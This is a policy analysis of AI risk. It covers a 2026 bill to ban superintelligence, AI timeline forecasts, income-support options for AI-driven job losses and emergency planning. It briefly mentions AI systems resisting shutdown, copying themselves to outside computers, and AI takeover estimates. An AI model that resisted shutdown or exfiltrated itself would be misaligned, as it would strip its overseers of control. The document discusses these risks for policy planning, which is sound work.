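A September 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar responds to similar fears. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek international agreements to prevent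 superintelligence elsewhere.

The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary dated 3 September, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Prosecutors could have argued that this included models already on sale, which match skilled people at programming, mathematics and much else. When the sponsors unveiled the bill on 23 September, they defined superintelligence as AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Today's models probably don't meet that definition, though a court would need some way to count domains to decide.

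Both versions also covered AI capable of disempowering humanity. That part is closer to the actual danger but harder to apply, because nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government.

Even with the narrower definition, the bill may ban existing models. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article critical of the bill, points to a separate ban on "precursor" characteristics, which are traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six and bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers.

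The sponsors said in their announcement that current models can do both. If they are right, their bill would outlaw the leading AI systems now in use. The bill would punish reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

Sanders and Casar seem willing to accept that consequence. They regard today's models as evidence that developers have already gone too far, and Sanders told reporters that a driver heading for a cliff should brake rather than ease off the accelerator. He would "rather be called an alarmist" than be a father or grandfather "asleep at the wheel". Their position is consistent as a plan for the extreme case, because if automated research leads to a loss of control, a ban that applies only to finished superintelligence comes too late.

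In the ordinary case, the precursor ban would do a lot of harm. The skills that let a model help with AI research are largely the ones that make it a good programmer, and businesses pay for those. A model that can break into computers can also help their owners find weak points, so the ban on hacking traits could deprive defenders of a useful tool, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear. They also object in principle to restricting people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that others can reasonably reject, and this objection is stronger when the penalty is prison.

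A law of this kind would be harder to relax than the recombinant DNA rules, which were only funding conditions. The bill has some flexibility, because the pause ends when the new department has its rules ready. But unless the department could shorten the list of precursor traits, Congress would have to pass another law to remove a trait that proved harmless.

Other parts would be useful whether or not superintelligence is developed. The department would monitor advanced systems for dangerous capabilities and supervise the removal of those capabilities. They include the ability to resist a shutdown command, which would be a problem even in a system far short of superintelligence.

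The bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump told the United Nations that week that his government would encourage superintelligence. In November Casar proposed that the next Congress prioritize a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. He hoped some Republicans would support it.

A narrow ban would cost much less if AI proved normal, since companies could go on selling and using their models. But it would be hard to write. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its systems completed 26% of its internal AI research with only general direction from people, up from 1% in March, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). Legislators would have to decide what share is too much. The September bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once,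 without defining it.

### What the two camps agreed on

In July 2025, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. That November, Asterisk published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft, and his co-authors were Narayanan and Kapoor, along with Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who had co-written *AI 2027*.

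They agreed that developers had not solved alignment and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They therefore opposed giving AI autonomous control of critical systems, such as data centres, nuclear weapons or government decisions. They wanted developers to disclose their safety measures and let independent auditors test their systems. They also wanted whistleblowers to have stronger protection and governments to have technical experts who could follow the industry. They all thought rapid, secret improvement in AI would be dangerous, though Narayanan and Kapoor doubted it would happen.

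They also agreed that AI should generally spread through the economy, because people benefit from it and learn about its weaknesses. This is a significant concession for *AI 2027*, whose other proposals would slow the most advanced development. A government could do both by encouraging people to use existing models while limiting the training of much stronger ones.

Both sides agreed that AI would be a fairly normal technology until strong AGI, which the statement describes as AI that can do virtually everything people can do just as well, but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that strong AGI within a decade would not be normal at all, but they disagreed about when to expect it. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. For weaker systems, both sides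 would rely partly on controls that work even when a model is misaligned. Only Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expected those controls to fail as AI becomes more capable than people.

### The shared forecasts a year later

Both camps made the short-term forecasts together, so these forecasts are a good test of how well anyone can predict AI progress. The camps thought AI might match or beat experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. That now looks cautious. Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to benchmark progress as fast as the past year's, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

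The statement also forecast that in early 2029 AI would still not be able to discover new science independently. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that the proof first ran to 17.4 million lines of computer-checked code, which Anthropic used Claude to shorten to 76,000. Alpöge guided the approach at first, so one could argue that Claude did not make the discovery independently. But few people in 2025 would have called the forecast nearly right if they had known about this proof.

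They also wrote that AI would not work autonomously for long periods before strong AGI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures this ability by a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best models in March 2025.

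Agents' results on work inside the companies look less impressive. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. By that measure, the length of real research task that agents can complete half the time is about a tenth of METR's figure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam bases his case against forecasts of imminent superintelligence mainly on this gap. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* implied.

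Narayanan and Kapoor correctly predicted this kind of gap between benchmarks and useful work. But OpenAI's success rate on those tasks was only 23% in March. An AI whose useful work lags behind its benchmark scores by about a year, and improves almost as fast as they do, would delay the extreme case without preventing it.

The forecast about everyday tasks is harder to judge. None of the authors would have been very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They accepted that AI might often succeed, but doubted that it would be as dependable as a travel agent, who might pick an inconvenient flight but would not send a customer to London by mistake. Consumer agents now make purchases through their users' accounts, but their being on sale does not show how often they fail. OpenAI opened its own agent, Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December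 2026 (*OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, Fortune, December 2026).

They also expected that people would still do most jobs in early 2029. That forecast has held so far, with US unemployment at 4.0% in November 2026. AI has advanced faster in mathematics and software than the shared forecasts suggested, but it has not yet changed the rest of the economy as much.

### When forecasters expect AI to overtake people

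The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development comes from a METR investigation inside Anthropic, summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing.

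The two camps disagree mainly about those bottlenecks. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data and experience to limit what automated research can achieve. In the joint statement, they conceded that their thesis would be more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. Anthropic removed the detailed analysis of bottlenecks from the published report, so the public cannot see the evidence that bears most directly on the dispute. This is a good argument for the transparency rules that both sides support.

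After the report appeared, all the forecasters at the AI Futures Project expected an AI able to do all AI research to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. Lifland's median had been about 2030. Mowshowitz thinks they may be shifting their forecasts too far, too fast. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also moved his forecast earlier that month, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). The researcher Ege Erdil gave a much later date in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published.

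| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can do all AI research is likely in 2027; 35% to 65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Somewhat under 50% for AI that can do all AI research in 2027 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030 |
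| Erdil, November 2026 | About 20% for an intelligence explosion and AI better than any expert before 2029; median of 2040 for full automation |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, November 2025 | People outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years |

The table covers a handful of prominent people forecasting different milestones, so it does not show what most researchers think. Their forecasts still vary enough to include both of the futures that planners must consider. In the three-plan example, plan A was the best choice whenever the extreme case had more than a 13% chance, so even Erdil's 20% would justify it. But that example assumed that the plan would work, and Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that nonproliferation would.

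Estimates of the harm vary as well. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if companies build AI as fast and easily as they can, and hopes that people will do better. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, estimates a 10% to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, and thinks Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. As Narayanan and Kapoor would point out, none of these numbers is based on a record of similar events, but neither is any confident estimate that the risk is small.

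Forecasts that change by several years in a few months are a poor basis for a plan tied to one date. Between April and November 2025, *AI 2027* pushed its median dates for strong AGI back by two to four years, and a year later it was predicting very rapid change within months. Mowshowitz sensibly concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when nothing decisive happens in 2027.

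### Preparing for both futures

In July 2026 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit group, and the Windfall Trust brought 46 people from AI companies, unions and other organisations to Washington to study two very different futures. The participants worked backwards from each future to find actions that would be worth taking in 2026 in either case, as Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* (2026) describes.

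A paper by Hinton and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, who wrote in a personal capacity, comes closer to a full adaptive plan. According to InfoCom, they want government inspectors inside the leading companies. Companies would have to report how much of their research AI does, how fast it is advancing and how far AI takes part in important research decisions. Governments would prepare limits on the rate of improvement and powers to stop dangerous experiments. The researchers accept that scarce hardware, diminishing returns or the difficulty of full automation might prevent an intelligence explosion. In that case, companies would have filed reports and governments would hold powers they never used.

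Such a plan works only if the response is ready before the trigger appears. METR estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. If that continued, they would grow about 32-fold in 18 months, and about 300-fold in the 30 months that the National Institutes of Health took to first revise its recombinant DNA rules. Progress may well slow down, but a legislature that waits for the warning before it starts drafting is relying on that slowdown.

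The table sorts the main proposals by their likely effect in each future.

| Measure | If AI remains a normal technology | If superintelligence comes soon |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency rules, independent audits and whistleblower protection | Helps | Helps |
| Technical experts in government | Helps | Helps |
| Keeping AI from autonomous control of critical systems | Helps | Helps |
| Stronger defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons | Helps | Helps, but may not be enough |
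| Reports on how much AI research is automated | Helps a little, at low cost | Helps, if governments can act on them in time |
| Ban on recursive self-improvement only | Harms somewhat, by slowing research | Helps, if legislators can define it and other countries join |
| Open release of the most powerful models | Helps | Harms, and is very hard to reverse |
| Several competing regulators | Helps | May harm, by making central control harder |
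| Licences that limit who may build powerful AI | Harms | May help, until someone steals or copies a model |
| Pause on advanced AI development | Harms, more so the longer it lasts | Helps, if other countries also stop |
| Treaty limiting computing power | Harms | Helps, if governments can verify it |
| Ban on any system with a precursor trait | Harms severely | Helps, if other countries do the same |

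## Income support for job losses from AI

Many people could lose their jobs to AI even if it never becomes superintelligent. Governments that want to support them have to decide what kind of job loss to prepare for. In ordinary displacement, some occupations shrink and most workers who lose their jobs find others, as typists and telephone operators did. They need money for some months and perhaps help changing occupations, and taxes on other people's wages can pay for both. In mass automation, machines do most work more cheaply than people can, and wages stop being the main source of income. Many households then need support indefinitely, and governments have to fund it from sources other than wages.

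*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the American economy to 2030. In its model, AI automates part of the work in management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62% of workers. The paper describes three scenarios without assigning them probabilities.

| Result in 2030 | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|
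| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Wages in office and professional jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Income from capital, compared with no AI | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |

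Even the extreme scenario falls well short of mass automation. Total labour income is about what it would have been without AI, but much of it moves from office workers to manual workers such as electricians, and nearly all the extra output goes to owners of capital. Manual workers do well partly because the model leaves out advances in robots. It also leaves out the fall in spending when people lose their income, an omission that Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) criticised. Including that effect would probably raise the model's unemployment figures.

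### The American labour market in late 2026

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, although economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Unemployment still fell to 4.0%, from 4.5% a year earlier, partly because 178,000 people left the labour force during the month. ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* (2026) reports that about 6.9 million people were unemployed, 28% of them for at least 27 weeks.

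Economists disagree about how much of the recent job loss is due to AI. Bill Adams, chief economist at Fifth Third Commercial Bank, said it was not an "AI Jobspocalypse" in Missoula Current's *Job gains shrivel in November as people flee labor market* (2026). Employers had nearly 7.4 million openings, and layoffs in October were the lowest since mid-2024. Adams thinks AI is holding back hiring in some industries and creating jobs in others. Data centre construction partly explains why building firms added 95,000 jobs between January and October, after cutting 4,000 in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026).

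There are also signs of harm. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) cites evidence that employment has grown more slowly for entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Low layoffs don't contradict this, because companies can hire fewer graduates without laying anyone off. Samuel Tombs of Pantheon Macroeconomics expects job growth to slow to 50,000 a month in early 2027, partly because companies are using AI for work that people used to do.

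Korinek and colleagues think the figures are consistent with either a small effect or the beginning of a very large one. Their three scenarios start from the same point in mid-2026, and almost all the differences between them appear after 2027. An unemployment rate of 4% is therefore not enough for a government to rule out the extreme scenario.

### Unemployment insurance and wage insurance

Unemployment insurance pays people part of their former wage for a limited time while they look for work. In most American states the limit is 26 weeks. Since 1970 a federal programme has added weeks in states with high unemployment, but Anthropic notes that its triggers can act late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Research from the last two recessions found that longer benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work and helped families keep up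 essential spending.

The cost of income support rises when people lose jobs and falls when they find new ones. If every unemployed American received $500 a week, the annual cost would be about $180 billion at today's unemployment rate and $530 billion at 11.9%. Even the larger sum is little more than 1% of output in the extreme scenario. Under mass automation, the difficulty is deciding whom to pay and how much. A 22-year-old who has never had a job has no former wage to replace, and it is hard to justify paying a former lawyer more than a former cleaner when both have been out of work for several years. Anthropic suggests gradually moving benefits towards the same amount for everyone.

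Wage insurance helps people whose new job pays less than their old one. An American programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade paid those aged 50 or over up to half the difference for up to two years. Someone whose pay fell from $48,000 to $40,000 could receive $4,000 a year. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) used the age limit to measure the programme's effect. They followed 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms and compared those who lost their jobs just after turning 50 with those who lost them just before. Other rules, such as those for disability benefits, also change at 50, so they made the same comparison among workers whose applications the government had refused, and subtracted that difference from the first.

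Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, but the others had caught up after four years. Over those four years, eligible workers earned over $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy, compared with average earnings of $68,630 for workers just under the age limit. The government recovered more in taxes and unused unemployment benefits than it spent.

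Trials in Canada and Germany had weaker results, but both programmes were small and hard to use. Canadians had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and Germans had to apply before starting work. The American study is better evidence for a simple programme, at least for workers around 50.

It is doubtful that wage insurance would pay for itself in a larger crisis. It works mainly by getting people back to work sooner, and when jobs are scarce, a person who searches harder may take a job that someone else would have found. The United States had slightly more vacancies than unemployed people in November 2026, but at 11.9% unemployment, about 20 million people would be unemployed. Wage insurance would do little in mass automation, because it pays nothing to people who can't find a job.

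### Retraining

Evaluations of retraining have found mixed results. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, studied 20 years of the same trade programme, which combined retraining with longer unemployment benefits. Government investigators decided which groups of workers qualified, and some were more lenient than others. Cases reached them more or less at random, so Hyman could compare similar workers who received different decisions. Those who qualified earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but by the tenth year they no longer earned more than the others.

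*Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), a later study of Virginia workers, suggested that wage insurance and retraining may have similar long-run effects. Wage insurance gets people into work sooner, while trainees give up pay during the course, and this lost pay is often the largest cost of retraining.

Anthropic also cites a national evaluation in which career counselling and job-search help raised earnings modestly. Short courses linked to particular employers have produced larger gains. But many of these courses selected motivated low-wage workers and moved them into better-paid jobs, so the results may not apply to a laid-off accountant.

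The value of retraining also depends on where automation stops. In the extreme scenario, wages outside office work are 34% higher than they would have been without AI, so an accountant who became an electrician could do well. But according to Korinek and colleagues, only about 10% of unemployed managers and professionals who find work now take a job outside the office and professional occupations. And if robots can later do electrical work too, the accountant will have retrained for a job that is also being automated.

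### What a universal payment would cost

A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Its annual cost is

number of people × payment per person.

Official figures in IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026) imply that about 276 million Americans are aged 16 or over. Paying each of them $1,000 a month would cost $3.3 trillion a year, or about 10% of US annual output of roughly $32 trillion. That is more than half of what the federal government collects in taxes, but each payment would replace only about 18% of average private-sector pay.

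The table shows how the sum changes in two other cases. The middle column applies the changes in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario to today's economy. The last column is a simple illustration of mass automation, in which output doubles and labour's share falls to 20%.

| | Ordinary year | Extreme scenario | Mass automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | $32 trillion | $42 trillion | $64 trillion |
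| Labour income | $19 trillion | $19 trillion | $13 trillion |
| Capital income | $13 trillion | $23 trillion | $51 trillion |
| Cost of the payment as a share of output | 10% | 8% | 5% |
| Tax needed if only labour income pays | 17% | 17% | 26% |
| Tax needed if only capital income pays | 26% | 14% | 6% |

The payment becomes easier to afford as the need for it grows, but only if the government can tax capital. A payment of $50,000 a year, closer to a full wage, would cost 43% of today's output. Under mass automation, it would cost more than all wages combined but only 27% of capital income.

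These are gross costs. Someone who pays $12,000 more in tax and receives $12,000 is no worse off, and the payment could replace some existing benefits. But part of capital income goes to replacing worn-out equipment, so the tax rate on actual profits would have to be higher than the table shows.

A fixed payment would also lose value relative to other incomes in a fast-growing economy. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) therefore recommends linking the payment to output or capital. A $12,000 payment that stayed at the same share of output would rise to about $15,900 in the extreme scenario and $24,000 in the mass automation scenario.

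*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that replace workers who are also their customers. A firm that automates a job saves the whole wage but loses only a small part of the worker's spending, because the worker also bought from other firms. As a result, firms automate more than is good for them as a group. In this model, a basic income, even a generous one, protects living standards but doesn't change that incentive. Wage insurance reduces the loss of spending by restoring more of the worker's income. A tax on automation would change the incentive directly, but where automation does little harm, it would discourage useful investment.

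### What cash trials can and cannot show

The nonprofit OpenResearch ran one of the largest American trials of unconditional cash, partly funded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It randomly assigned 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others to receive $50 a month. The first results, in 2024, showed that the larger payment reduced work by about 1.3 hours a week and employment by two percentage points. Excluding the payments, recipients' incomes fell by about $1,500 a year, an eighth of the $12,000 they received annually. Growiec and colleagues report that trials of basic income have generally found limited effects on work and improvements in well-being.

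These trials are useful evidence about giving cash to some people in an ordinary economy, but they are less informative about a national programme. Outside donors or distant taxpayers provide the money, so nobody in the trial areas pays the 17% tax on wages that could finance a universal payment. A few thousand recipients also can't change the general level of wages or rents, and people may be reluctant to give up a good job for a payment that ends after three years.

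Mass automation would also change what the trial results mean. When jobs are plentiful, recipients who work less produce less and pay less tax, but it hardly matters if some people stop looking for work when there are few jobs. Marinescu (2025) makes this point in *Resilient by Design* and proposes separate safety nets for short-lived unemployment and lasting job scarcity. No trial has tested what happens to a town where most people have no prospect of work, or whether voters would keep paying for a programme on which most of them depended.

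### Public stakes in AI companies

Governments could also give people a share of the companies that profit from automation. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would place half the stock of the largest American AI companies in a public fund. The fund would hold about $7 trillion at current valuations, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Paying out 5% a year would give every American just over $1,000. Alaska's oil fund already pays residents $1,000 to $2,000 a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies*.

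The payment would rise and fall with the value of AI companies, so it would be largest when automation was most profitable. But the fund would have to become about twelve times as valuable to pay everyone $1,000 a month. Sanders says the companies would bear any losses, but a fall in the value of their shares would still reduce the dividend. His claim is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the shares.

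Taking half of a company's stock could also discourage people from investing in future companies, even if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. The bill would apply to any company with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue and would require companies to separate their AI businesses from their other businesses. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) notes that a huge number of companies could count as AI companies.

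Anthropic proposes a milder version, in which the government would extend the investment accounts it has begun to open for newborn children to young workers and people in occupations exposed to AI. Some accounts could contain shares in AI companies. The accounts would take many years to grow substantially. At a return of 6.5% a year, $1,000 grows to about $1,290 in four years and $3,520 in twenty. Anthropic would let people withdraw money for retraining or moving house, while Growiec and colleagues argue that nobody should be able to transfer such holdings, because transfers would concentrate ownership again. Allowing withdrawals is more useful when job losses are ordinary, but under mass automation, people who had already spent their accounts would have little left.

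### Taxes on wages, consumption and capital

Modern governments depend heavily on taxing wages. A 30% tax on labour income raises revenue equal to 18% of output when labour receives 60% of output, but only 3% when labour receives 10%. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) recommends relying mainly on consumption taxes as labour's share of output falls. Owners of capital pay such a tax when they spend their profits, and a steady rate doesn't discourage them from saving. Poor people usually spend a larger share of their income, so the tax alone would take a larger share of it. They can still gain if the government returns the revenue in equal payments to everyone.

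Korinek and Lockwood would postpone taxes on computing power and robots. While people still do the consuming, these taxes resemble taxes on machinery and would reduce investment. They become more useful if AI systems begin to use most resources for purposes other than human consumption. In the meantime, a government could tax unusually high profits. Taxing only the profit above what investors needed to go ahead does not deter them, but officials would struggle to distinguish this excess from a reward for taking risks.

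Growiec and colleagues put more emphasis on taxing or sharing capital. They expect a tax on AI use to raise less over time, because in their model software becomes abundant and most income goes to the owners of scarce chips and robots. But their model leaves out investment decisions, so it can't show how much a high capital tax would discourage people from building chips and robots. Korinek and Lockwood's caution seems better suited to an economy that may never reach mass automation.

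Countries that import AI would have a harder time paying for income support. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) estimates that automation could raise the value of European production by 12% and still strain public budgets, because European countries tax capital more lightly than labour. The strain would be worse if foreigners owned the new capital. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) finds that Britain could afford its safety net only by taxing the profits that American AI companies make there but record elsewhere.

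Other economists see no reason to change taxes yet. Long (2026) argues in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* that governments should not redesign the tax base on the assumption that labour income will fall. Labour's share would hardly change in the modest scenario, so this is reasonable advice against imposing large new taxes now, though it is a weaker argument against learning how to collect them.

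### Benefits that grow automatically

A government that doesn't know whether job losses will be ordinary or extreme can pass a law that expands support when specified warning signs appear. Anthropic proposes three levels of response, triggered mainly by the unemployment rate. At about 5% unemployment, it recommends wage insurance, training grants and investment accounts. At about 10%, the government would automatically extend unemployment insurance and help people whose benefits had run out. It might also limit how fast companies replaced workers. If unemployment passed its historical peaks, permanent income support and new taxes might become necessary.

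Unemployment alone would be a poor trigger for the more serious measures. In the substantial scenario it reaches only 4.6%, yet labour's share of income falls almost as much in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980. In the extreme scenario unemployment is 11.9%, still below the 14.8% of April 2020, so Anthropic's highest level of measures would not begin. The unemployment rate can also fall because people stop looking for work. Anthropic recognises some of these problems and recommends watching wages, labour force participation and labour's share of income as well.

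A law could use the division of income directly. Suppose it paid out, in equal amounts to everyone aged 16 or over, half of any capital income above 40% of output. Using the same $32 trillion economy, the annual payments would be:

| Scenario | Capital's share of income | Payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40.0% | $0 |
| Modest change | 40.6% | $350 |
| Substantial change | 43.9% | $2,450 |
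| Extreme change | 54.8% | $11,400 |

Such a rule would cost nothing in an ordinary year and would come close to a basic income in the extreme scenario. But capital's share also changes for reasons unrelated to AI, and statisticians revise the figures long afterward, so someone who lost a job this month would still need unemployment insurance.

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund and safety-net programmes that could respond quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* objects to limiting aid to industries disrupted by AI, the way the old trade programme limited it to industries exposed to imports. Officials would have to decide whether AI had caused each layoff, even though economists disagree about its effect on the whole labour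 market. If total unemployment or labour's share of income triggered the aid instead, nobody would have to identify the cause.

### Building the system before it is needed

Automatic benefits work only if an agency can pay them. During the pandemic, many American states ran unemployment insurance on old computer systems that took months to carry out emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) describes a model in which unemployment increases slowly as AI improves and then jumps, so a gradual rise in job losses may not leave time to repair these systems.

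New taxes take even longer to set up. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, points out that governments created the welfare state, the modern income tax and value-added tax in response to major economic changes, sometimes belatedly. The United States still has no national consumption tax, so Congress would have to agree on one and an agency would have to learn to collect it, perhaps while revenue from taxes on wages was already falling. Korinek and Lockwood therefore recommend strengthening consumption taxes and building public investment funds early.

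Some of this preparation costs little and helps in both cases. Faster claims systems would be useful in any recession, and better statistics on AI and employment would help officials choose the right response. A full basic income, by contrast, would require large new taxes in every ordinary year.

Preparing only for ordinary displacement is also risky. Tax credits for companies that keep workers can preserve jobs during a temporary shock, but they may also keep unproductive firms alive. Anthropic warns that if the change is permanent, some such measures could make matters worse by tying people's incomes more closely to disappearing jobs, and it expects some would then be phased out. Companies and workers who rely on them may resist, so an expiry date in the original law would make them easier to end.

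## Government preparation for AI emergencies

Governments can build income support over several years, but they might have only hours to respond to an AI emergency. For example, an AI system might copy itself from its developer's computers to rented ones, or help someone release a dangerous virus. Officials would need to know who was in charge, whom to call and what they could lawfully order. Most governments rank emergencies by likelihood and impact to decide which to plan for. This works fairly well for storms and power cuts, which have happened many times, but badly for new technology.

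### Ranking risks by likelihood and impact

British officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario for each national risk, estimate its probability, score its harm from one to five, and place the risk on a grid. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) counts 95 risks. Officials give a pandemic from an unknown pathogen a 5% to 25% chance and the highest score for harm.

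The grid has five bands of likelihood: under 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25%, and over 25%. A House of Lords committee that examined the method after Covid-19 reported in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) that estimates of likelihood can be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, especially where there are no statistics. A risk with a probability between 0.7% and 7% could belong in any of three bands, so planners learn very little from its position on the grid. The committee also found a bias against rare but very harmful risks.

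At that time, officials estimated the chance of each event over only the next two years. Roger Hargreaves, who ran the government's emergency planning office, told the committee that a shorter period allowed a more nuanced assessment. Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, disagreed: "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer."

A short horizon misleads planners most when a danger is growing. Suppose an event has a 0.1% chance of happening this year and the chance triples every year. The event would be in the second-lowest band if planners looked two years ahead, with a 0.4% chance of happening, but in the second-highest if they looked five years ahead, with a chance of about 12%.

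Officials also generally required evidence of at least a 1-in-100,000 chance that an event would occur in the next year, according to guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). For an attack, they could instead rely on credible evidence that someone had the intent and ability to carry it out. They could leave out a risk if they had too little evidence to assess it. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that the two-year horizon and the minimum likelihood exclude the kind of novel emergency that advanced AI might cause.

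The need for evidence is probably a bigger obstacle than the minimum likelihood or the time horizon. There is no record of AI catastrophes, so officials who insist on evidence can leave out even a danger that many experts take seriously. The minimum likelihood is very low. Someone who gives AI a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in the next ten years implies a chance of about 1 in 1,000 a year, 100 times the minimum. The government has also lengthened the horizon from two years to five for accidents and natural hazards, a change that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, welcomed in 2023. Officials still assess attacks over two years because those threats change faster.

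The government also classes AI as a chronic risk, meaning one that causes harm gradually, as climate change does. That label doesn't suit an AI system that breaks into a government website in a single morning. Officials do, however, have to consider how AI could worsen sudden emergencies, and they expect it to make cyberattacks faster and easier.

Some witnesses advised the Lords committee that planners should think less about causes and more about consequences, because different disasters often have similar effects. If an AI agent cut off a city's water, people would need the same water tankers as after a burst main. The British government now prepares for such common consequences, and this preparation would help in many AI emergencies. But to stop the agent, officials might also need the power to make a computing company disconnect a customer, which they would never need in a flood.

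### The American planning scenarios and Hurricane Katrina

In the mid-2000s American officials wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios and worked out which capabilities the country would need to handle them. According to Mengesha and colleagues, 12 of the 15 concerned terrorism, and this skewed the list of capabilities. Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast in August 2005 and flooded about 80% of New Orleans. More than a thousand people died, and survivors waited days for food, water and transport. The scenarios look like an obvious cause of the slow response.

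There is some evidence against them. Congressional auditors reported in July 2005 that almost three-quarters of that year's federal grants for emergency workers came from programmes focused on terrorism. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had also lost its independence in 2003, when it became part of the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created after the attacks of September 2001.

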